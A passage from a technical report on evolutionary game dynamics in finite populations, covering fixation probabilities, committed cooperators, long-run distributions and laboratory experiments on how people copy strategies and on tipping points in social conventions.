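where N is the population size and ξ is random noise with an average of zero. In one time unit, during which each agent reconsiders once on average, the noise typically moves the share of cooperators by √(x(1 − x)/N). With half the population cooperating, that is 5 percentage points among 100 agents and half a point among 10,000.

The noise disappears at x = 0 and x = 1, because agents cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. These states are absorbing, so the population can enter them but never leave. Without mutation or committed agents, every finite population eventually reaches one of them, because chance produces enough switches in the same direction. In hawk-dove, the infinite-population model instead predicts a permanent mixture.

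In 2005, Traulsen and colleagues measured how quickly finite populations approach the infinite-population prediction as they grow. They simulated the prisoner's dilemma described earlier a million times for each of several population sizes between about ten and ten thousand, starting with 10% defectors. At the time when the differential equation predicts exactly 50% defectors, they compared the simulated average with that prediction. The difference shrank in proportion to 1/N, and so did the variance between runs. A population ten times as large therefore had a tenth of the error in its average, while single runs deviated from the prediction by about a third as much. This held for proportional copying and for the Moran process, each compared with its own equation.

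A prisoner's dilemma is an easy test because selection favors defection at every x. The same paper also tests a harder game, the Battle of the Sexes. Under proportional copying, the infinite model predicts closed loops, but in any finite population the strategies spiral outwards until one disappears. Under the Moran process, the infinite model predicts an inward spiral. A finite population follows it only above a critical size, and below that size it also spirals outwards. The critical size falls as selection gets stronger.

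### Can a few cooperators take over?

In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, let φₖ be the probability that k cooperators in a population of N reach fixation, meaning that everyone eventually cooperates. Under the Fermi rule, the number of cooperators is exp(βc) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one, whatever the current number.

φₖ must equal the average of its two neighbours, weighted by these odds. Going from one cooperator to two therefore raises the probability of fixation exp(βc) times as much as going from none to one, going from two to three raises it exp(βc) times as much again, and so on. The N increases add up to 1, because N cooperators have already won. Summing the series gives

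φₖ = (exp(βck) − 1) / (exp(βcN) − 1).

The table applies this to the running prisoner's dilemma, where c = 1/2, with 100 agents.

| Cooperators at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0003 | 10⁻²² |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.007 |

In the first column, payoffs have no effect, and each agent's strategy is equally likely to take over. At β = 0.01, a single cooperator's strategy is almost as likely to take over as it is in the first column. At β = 1, it has no realistic chance, and even 90 cooperators in a population of 100 die out more than 99% of the time.

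Agents do not play against themselves, which raises the effective cost from c to c + b/(N − 1). The formula omits this correction, which would lower the table's 0.008 (0.00773 before rounding) to 0.00766 in the running game.

### Why βN matters

Population size and selection intensity enter the denominator only through the product βcN, which is 0.5 in the second column of the table and 50 in the last. Selection takes a time of roughly 1/(βc) to carry the population from one end to the other, and random changes over that time add up to about 1/√(βcN) of the population. These changes are small when βcN is much larger than 1, so the population stays close to the predicted curve, but when βcN is much smaller than 1, chance decides the outcome before selection has had much effect.

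The Fermi rule reduces to the replicator equation in the weak-selection limit, where β is small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. For a finite population to follow this equation closely, βN must also be large. With payoffs around 1, β = 0.1 meets both conditions in a population of 10,000 agents but not in one of 20.

Values of β from different papers need converting before they can be compared. Traulsen and colleagues add up each agent's payoffs over all its games instead of averaging them, so their β = 0.1 in a population of 20 is equivalent to β = 1.9 here.

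The equation with noise is an approximation, known as the diffusion approximation. It replaces βcN in the formula for φₖ with 2N tanh(βc/2), which is nearly the same when βc is small. For one cooperator among 100, it overstates the chance of fixation by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and by a factor of about 10¹³⁰ at β = 10. The probability is practically zero in both versions, but such errors also distort waiting times. Mobilia considers the approximation well suited to weak selection but recommends other methods for strong selection. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) uses such a method for games with a stable mixture, including under the Fermi rule.

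### Tipping points and mixtures

In a finite stag hunt, a population that starts near the tipping point could plausibly reach either outcome. In the running game, this zone extends about 1/√(βN) on either side of the tipping point. A start with 51% cooperators always leads to cooperation in the infinite model, but among 100 agents it does so only about half the time at any β. Among 10,000 agents, it leads to cooperation 84% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 10.

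In the running hawk-dove game, the share of cooperators fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 1/√(βN), which is 10 percentage points for 100 agents at β = 1. Eventually a fluctuation eliminates one of the strategies, but the wait is roughly proportional to exp(βN/8). For 100 agents it is about 600,000 time units at β = 1 and about 10⁵¹ at β = 10. Traulsen and Hauert report that, in general, the wait grows exponentially with both population size and selection intensity in games with a stable mixture.

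Which final state the population reaches depends on the rule that no agent plays against itself, though this rule hardly affects the earlier dynamics. In the running hawk-dove game, it makes universal defection exp(β) times as likely a final state as universal cooperation, at any population size. Traulsen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a snowdrift game among 20 agents, where cooperators took over about 15% of the time at β = 0.05 and about 2% of the time at β = 0.1. The cooperators' starting share, anywhere from 25% to 75%, made almost no difference because the population first moved to the mixture.

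Chance can also prevent a population from ever reaching the mixture. If one agent starts cooperating in a large population of defectors in the running hawk-dove example, the infinite-population model predicts that cooperation will spread to half the population. In a finite population using the Fermi rule, cooperation dies out early with probability exp(−β/2), which is 61% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 10.

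### How long committed cooperators take to win

If some agents always cooperate, none always defect, and ordinary agents copy the committed cooperators, universal cooperation is still absorbing but universal defection no longer is, because a defector can always find a cooperator to copy. Nakajima and Masuda point out that even one committed cooperator therefore guarantees full cooperation eventually, in a prisoner's dilemma as in any other game, so the important question is how long it takes.

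They calculated the expected time for the Moran process with N ordinary agents, starting from universal defection and holding z fixed as N grows. This time takes three forms, which match the phase portraits of the infinite-population model.

| Infinite model | Portrait | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation grows from every state | → → → → ● | proportional to N ln N |
| One stable mixture | → ● ← ← ○ | proportional to √N exp(γN) |
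| A stable mixture and a tipping point | → ● ← ○ → ● | proportional to √N exp(γN) |

Each ordinary agent updates once in N rounds on average, so the first wait is only about ln N updates per agent. In the other two cases, the population settles near the stable mixture and escapes only through a huge fluctuation. The number γ measures how hard the escape is. It falls as z rises and reaches zero at the infinite model's threshold. In the third case, a population that starts above the tipping point reaches full cooperation quickly.

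Without committed agents, weaker selection cannot make an exponentially long wait short, because the way the wait grows with population size N depends only on the signs of T − R and S − P. With committed agents, every game has a threshold selection intensity w below which the wait is short. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2, S = P = 0 and one committed cooperator for every ten ordinary agents, the threshold is w = 0.5. In Nakajima and Masuda's exact calculations, the expected time grows roughly like N ln N at w = 0.4 and exponentially at w = 1.

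For the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, with z = 0.1, the paper's general formula puts the threshold at w = 0.2. Its simplified formula for games of this type gives a negative number because it leaves out a factor of z in front of b.

They also prove that a threshold exists when fitness is exponential, which gives the same copying odds as the Fermi rule. In the running prisoner's dilemma with z = 0.1, the threshold under the Fermi rule is β = 2 ln(1.1), or about 0.19. With 100 ordinary agents and 10 committed cooperators, full cooperation takes about 90 time units at β = 0.1 and on the order of a trillion at β = 1. In the second case, the infinite model's prediction of 15% ordinary cooperators is wrong about the final state but holds for any period that anyone could observe.

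Kitching and colleagues studied the state in which such populations get stuck by calculating how often each number of cooperators occurs, given that the population has not yet reached full agreement. As the committed share grows, the most common state moves towards full agreement. They defined a finite population's threshold as the committed share at which the most common state is one agent short of full agreement. In their games, this threshold was close to the infinite model's even for a population of 100.

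The waiting time does not always show where the threshold is. Kitching and colleagues found that it falls smoothly as committed agents are added in games with a stable mixture, but drops abruptly in coordination games once the stable state and the tipping point have merged. In a version of their model without payoffs, in which large groups have disproportionate influence, the wait for 100 agents with a small committed share was around 10⁵⁰ generations.

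### Facilitators can fail

Nobody copies Mobilia's facilitators, so cooperation can still die out when they are present, and fixation is again probabilistic. If facilitators are a share F of N agents, the earlier formula for φₖ still applies, with the cost c replaced by c − bF and N replaced by the number of ordinary agents, N(1 − F).

With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the infinite-population model predicts that cooperation takes over once facilitators exceed 10% of the population. Mobilia calculated the chance that cooperation takes over from a single cooperator on both sides of this threshold, and confirmed each result with 200,000 simulated runs.

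| Population | Facilitators | Chance that one cooperator takes over | Chance if payoffs had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 8% | 0.03% | 0.54% |

Above the threshold, a lone cooperator is eight times as likely to take over as it would be by chance, but it fails 98% of the time. The infinite-population model correctly predicts the direction of selection but not the fate of a few individuals. Selection favours the takeover only if the facilitators' share exceeds c/b by a margin that shrinks as 1/N. Mobilia also found that facilitators lengthen the time until either strategy wins, because they bring the payoffs of cooperators and defectors closer together.

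### Committed agents on both sides

If each strategy has at least one committed agent, no state is absorbing and the population keeps changing for ever. The stationary distribution gives the fraction of time the population spends in each state over the long run.

Without committed agents, a stationary distribution requires mutation, and then the prediction can depend on which limit the modeller takes first. Sandholm recalls Binmore and Samuelson's result that, in hawk-dove, the population spends nearly all its time at the mixture if its size goes to infinity before the mutation rate goes to zero. With the limits in the opposite order, it spends nearly all its time with everybody using the same strategy.

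In the running example, a hawk-dove game with 100 agents at β = 1, the population leaves the mixture about once every 600,000 time units, but it leaves a uniform state soon after a mutation. It therefore spends most of its time in uniform states only if fewer than roughly one decision in 20 million is a mutation. With 1,000 agents, mutations would have to be rarer than one in 10⁵⁰ decisions.

Sandholm proves that committed agents on both sides remove this ambiguity, even if their number stays fixed while the population grows and their share shrinks to zero. The long-run prediction then matches the large-population prediction whichever limit is taken first, and even without mutation. In hawk-dove, that prediction is the mixture. His proof covers two strategies, and he conjectures that the result holds for more.

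The proof uses a function J(x), the integral of the logarithm of the copying odds from 0 to x. The time a large population spends near state x is roughly proportional to exp(N × J(x)), so the population concentrates where J is highest. Under the Fermi rule, the logarithm of the copying odds is βΔ, so J is β times the area under the payoff gap Δ. In the running hawk-dove game, J peaks at the mixture, where it is β/8 higher than at either end, and this difference gives the wait of exp(βN/8). In a coordination game, J is highest at one of the two ends. Under the Fermi rule, that end is full cooperation if cooperation is risk dominant.

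If the number of committed agents instead grows in proportion to the population, J gains an extra term that pulls the long-run distribution towards the mix of strategies the committed agents play.

### Same replicator equation, different long-run outcomes

Two rules with the same replicator equation can have different copying odds, and therefore a different J. In an online appendix, Sandholm shows that in some simple coordination games, imitation of success selects the safe equilibrium, while imitation driven by dissatisfaction selects the one with the higher payoff.

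A version of the stag hunt makes the difference easy to calculate. Two stag hunters earn 1 each, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 1/2. The payoff gap is x − 1/2, as in the running game, so the replicator equation has its tipping point at one half and favours neither strategy. Suppose agents copy in proportion either to the other's payoff or to how far their own payoff falls short of 1, with a tiny chance of copying in every case.

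| Rule | Copying odds | J(1) − J(0) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of success | 2x | ln 2 − 1 = −0.31 | everyone hunts hare |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 1 / (2(1 − x)) | 1 − ln 2 = 0.31 | everyone hunts stag |
| Fermi rule | exp(β(x − 1/2)) | 0 | a tie |

When nearly everybody hunts hare, a lone stag hunter earns almost nothing, so agents who imitate success hardly ever copy it. Agents who respond to dissatisfaction are content when nearly everybody hunts stag, and they seldom switch. Each rule therefore makes one of the two states much harder to leave, but leaving the other still takes exponentially long. Under imitation of success, for example, a population of stag hunters lasts for a time roughly proportional to exp(0.19N). Over any realistic period in a large population, the starting point decides the outcome, as the replicator equation predicts.

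### A ceiling on cooperation

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves a limit on cooperation in finite populations where nobody is committed and agents may differ in their payoffs. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed state, and random mutation is equally likely to produce either strategy, the long-run average share of cooperators is at most one half under either the Fermi rule or the Moran process.

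The proof compares the population with one in which everybody earns the same payoff. Neither strategy has an advantage in that case, so by symmetry each makes up half the population on average. Giving defectors higher payoffs makes every switch to defection at least as likely as before and every switch to cooperation at most as likely, so the average share of cooperators cannot rise above half.

The bound holds for any population size, selection intensity and mutation rate, but cooperation is usually far below it, as in the running example of a prisoner's dilemma with random exploration.

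The theorem matters more in games where cooperating would benefit the individual. In a public goods game, players contribute to a pot, which grows by a factor r and is then shared equally among all N players. If r exceeds N, each player earns more by contributing, whatever the others do. Defectors still earn more than contributors, because they receive the same share without paying, so agents who copy one another tend towards defection. Under the Fermi rule, r has no effect, because everyone's share of the pot is the same and cancels out of the payoff difference.

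Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run share of cooperators for 28,000 parameter combinations under each rule, in groups of two to eight players. The share never exceeded one half under the Fermi rule or the Moran process. Under introspection, in which a player compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching, the share exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations with r above N. Simulations with up to 100 players showed the same pattern.

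Foster and colleagues' model has no committed agents. Enough committed cooperators can push cooperation above the ceiling, as they did in the running prisoner's dilemma example at β = 1. In the model's terms, a committed cooperator is a player that mutates at every step, always to cooperation, which violates the assumption that mutation favours neither strategy.

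## Which copying rule fits how people behave?

In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, full cooperation requires one committed cooperator for every twenty ordinary agents under the Moran process at w = 0.1, but 147 committed cooperators for every ordinary agent under the Fermi rule at β = 10. Which ratio fits people better depends on how readily they copy someone who earns less, and a few laboratory experiments provide some evidence on this.

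### Measuring selection intensity

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 German biology students play a prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of 16. Each group occupied a virtual 4-by-4 grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, each student made one choice against all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, and the computer reshuffled them every round in the other ten.

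Mutual cooperation paid 30 cents each and mutual defection paid 10. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Subtracting 10 cents from each payoff and dividing by 20 gives the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example.

Traulsen and colleagues compared each student with the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice, and fitted the Fermi curve to the chance that the student switched. They estimated β = 1.20, with an error of 0.25. Their method differs slightly from the Fermi rule, in which agents pick their role model at random. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), which reanalyses the same data, points out that this random choice would make the original rule hard to test, because nobody can observe whom a student had in mind.

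Neither paper gives a unit for β. The reanalysis found β = 0.15 with fixed neighbours and 0.17 with reshuffled ones, which fits the earlier 1.20 only if payoffs are in euros in the first paper and in steps of 10 cents, the unit on the students' screens, in the second. One point in the running game corresponds to 20 cents in each of four games, or 80 cents a round, so a β per euro must be multiplied by 0.8 to get a β per point.

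| Fit | β as published | β in the running game | Copying odds | Committed share needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, one curve | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Traulsen and colleagues, separate curves for cooperators and defectors | 0.67 and 0.99 | 0.54 and 0.79 | 0.39 | 61% |
| Grujić and colleagues, fixed neighbours | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| Grujić and colleagues, reshuffled neighbours | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 57% |

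The last three fits include a constant that lets people switch more or less than half the time when earnings are equal. At equal earnings, the separate curves for cooperators and defectors give switching rates of 53% and 31%, whereas the Fermi rule gives 50% for both. The defectors' lower rate reduces the copying odds, and committed cooperators then need to be a majority.

Masuda cited this experiment as evidence that selection among humans is fairly weak. But β = 0.96 is about twice the value in his own test of the Fermi rule, and it requires about twelve times as many committed cooperators as his favourable case of w = 0.1.

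### A line or a curve?

Neither Traulsen and colleagues nor the later analyses of copying described below fitted a linear rule. The linear and Fermi rules would have been hard to distinguish with Traulsen and colleagues' data. At β = 1.20 per euro, a straight line with the same slope at equal earnings stays within two percentage points of the Fermi curve for differences of up to 80 cents, and the uncertainty in β changes the predicted chance of switching by more than that. The two rules differ clearly only near the largest possible difference, 1.60 euros, where the chance of switching is 98% on the line and 87% on the curve.

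For committed agents, the choice of copying rule hardly matters at this strength of selection, because the two rules give nearly the same odds of copying in the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example.

### Switching with nobody to copy

Students also switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round 28% of the time, though this is based on just 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors started cooperating 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases. These rates fell as the game went on, but they are far above the 1% used earlier for random exploration.

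Traulsen and colleagues' summary formula adds these rates to the separate curves. That seems to count them twice, because the team had already fitted the curves to all switches, prompted or not.

With this much unprompted switching, no number of committed cooperators produces full cooperation. Suppose half of all decisions are random, which gives a 25% chance of switching unprompted, and the rest follow the Fermi rule at β = 0.96. Without committed agents, 44% of the population cooperates in the long run. With 0.62 committed cooperators per ordinary agent, just enough for full cooperation under the Fermi rule alone, 53% of ordinary agents cooperate.

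The students did not behave like this model either. About 70% cooperated in the first round, but roughly 15% did by the end.

### Do people look at earnings at all?

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 volunteers in Madrid on a 13-by-13 grid with eight neighbours each. More than 70% of choices matched the choice of the best-earning player nearby, but this is weak evidence of imitation because players had only two options. The match was about as good when the researchers shuffled the players' positions in the data a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of choices. In a questionnaire afterwards, no volunteer claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

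The number of neighbours who had cooperated, together with the player's own last move, did predict the player's choice. After cooperating, players were more likely to cooperate again the more neighbours had done so. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated, and sometimes less likely. Grujić and her co-authors call this "moody" conditional cooperation.

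*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compared the German and Madrid data with a third experiment, on 625 people in Zaragoza. Its co-authors included Traulsen, Semmann and Milinski, who had run the German experiment. Moody conditional cooperation fitted all three data sets, but the Fermi curve fitted only the German one. Once the team sorted the German decisions by the number of cooperating neighbours, differences in earnings no longer predicted switching better than chance.

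A Fermi-like curve can arise without anyone comparing earnings, because neighbours' choices affect both what a player earns and whether that player keeps cooperating. A cooperator among defectors is likely to stop cooperating and also likely to be earning much less than those defectors. When Grujić and colleagues simulated moody conditional cooperators who ignored earnings, the Fermi-like pattern appeared, but simulated players who followed the Fermi rule did not reproduce the moody pattern.

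The choice of copying rule greatly changes the predicted effect of committed agents. In the 2012 reanalysis, the probability that a student who had just cooperated would do so again rose from 20% when no neighbour cooperated to 55% when all did. For a student who had just defected, the probability of cooperating fell from 22% to 14% over the same range. A large well-mixed population with these probabilities would settle at 22% cooperation, fairly close to what the experiments found. Adding one committed cooperator per ordinary agent would raise cooperation among ordinary agents to 23%, and no number of them could raise it above 24%. With one committed cooperator per ordinary agent, the Fermi rule at β = 0.96 predicts 100% cooperation among ordinary agents.

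That calculation goes beyond the data, since no student faced a large bloc of permanent cooperators. It is also unclear how far conditional cooperation persists in a well-mixed population. The German students behaved much the same with fixed and reshuffled neighbours, but in Madrid the response to neighbours looked very different when neighbours changed every round.

Some of the Madrid players behaved like committed agents without being told to, mostly by defecting. In the first run, 15 of the 169 always defected and one always cooperated. When the same people later played on a grid again, 33 always defected and six always cooperated.

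### Showing and hiding earnings

Jelena Grujić, who led these analyses, later tested this directly with Lenaerts. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), they had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4-by-4 grids. All saw what their neighbours did, but only 80 also saw what their neighbours earned. If people ignored earnings, the two groups should have behaved alike.

Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both groups, but switching followed differences in earnings more closely when players could see those differences. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that rules based on comparing payoffs, such as the Fermi rule, are more likely to be related to how people behave. They acknowledge that players may simply have reacted emotionally to being behind.

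Their game gave 5 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. This 4-point difference adds up to 16 points over four games, which corresponds to one point in the running game. When earnings were visible, the fitted slope was 0.064 per point, which converts to β ≈ 1.0 on the scale used earlier, very close to the German estimate. When earnings were hidden, the slope was 0.026, or β ≈ 0.4.

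So about two fifths of the apparent response to earnings appeared even when players couldn't see earnings, as expected from the 2014 comparison. The part that depends on seeing earnings is closer to β = 0.6. The difference between the groups is probably real, but the tiny p-values make it look more certain than it is, because the analysis treats each decision as independent when there were only nine sessions.

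The two accounts may be compatible. *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues, 2014) models agents who sometimes copy a random neighbour whatever it earns and otherwise copy the best earner. Vilone and colleagues suggest that this mixture may explain moody conditional cooperation. If people sometimes copy blindly, committed cooperators gain influence.

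Newer work mostly models other kinds of learning instead of re-estimating the copying curve. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) combines trial and error with copying in which payoffs have little influence. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models players who compare their payoff with what they would have earned from another strategy, on the grounds that copying makes less sense when people have different partners. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment with 606 participants, but it studied how people learn from others' information and actions, not a social dilemma.

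*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) still relies on the German experiment for its claim that imitation leaves up to 38% of strategy changes unexplained. The 38% is the fitted share of first-round choices that differed from the best earner's, and the same fit gives 15% by round 25.

### Committed minorities in the laboratory

The best-known test of a committed minority used a coordination game. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both the same face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Centola and colleagues note that the groups were well-mixed.

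Each group soon agreed on a name. Then confederates joined and insisted on a new one. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. When the confederates' share was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others did. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

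The running stag hunt example also has its tipping point at one half, so it can serve as a comparison. Under the Fermi rule, a threshold between 21% and 25% corresponds to β between about 6 and 8. If β were around 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, even the smallest of these minorities should have won. The stakes differed, though, so the two values of β need not agree.

People in this experiment also probably weren't comparing payoffs. Two partners either matched or didn't, so they always earned the same as each other, and nobody saw how the rest of the group was doing. Centola and colleagues instead assume that people remember their recent partners and choose the name most likely to match the next one. With a memory of 9 to 13 rounds, this rule correctly predicted 80% of individual choices. For large populations with a memory of 12 rounds, it predicts a critical share of 24.3%.

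The threshold is below one half because some people meet the new name unusually often by chance. When 25% of the group uses it, about one person in 70 will have met it in most of their last twelve rounds and will switch. At 15%, about one in 1,500 will. Each switch makes the new name more common and further switches more likely, so at 25% the change sustains itself. If people instead responded to the exact current shares, the minority would have to reach half the population, as under the Fermi rule with very large β.

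Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere, and in their model it is lower for people with shorter memories. The result also does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where switching to cooperation never raises a player's own payoff, however many others have switched.
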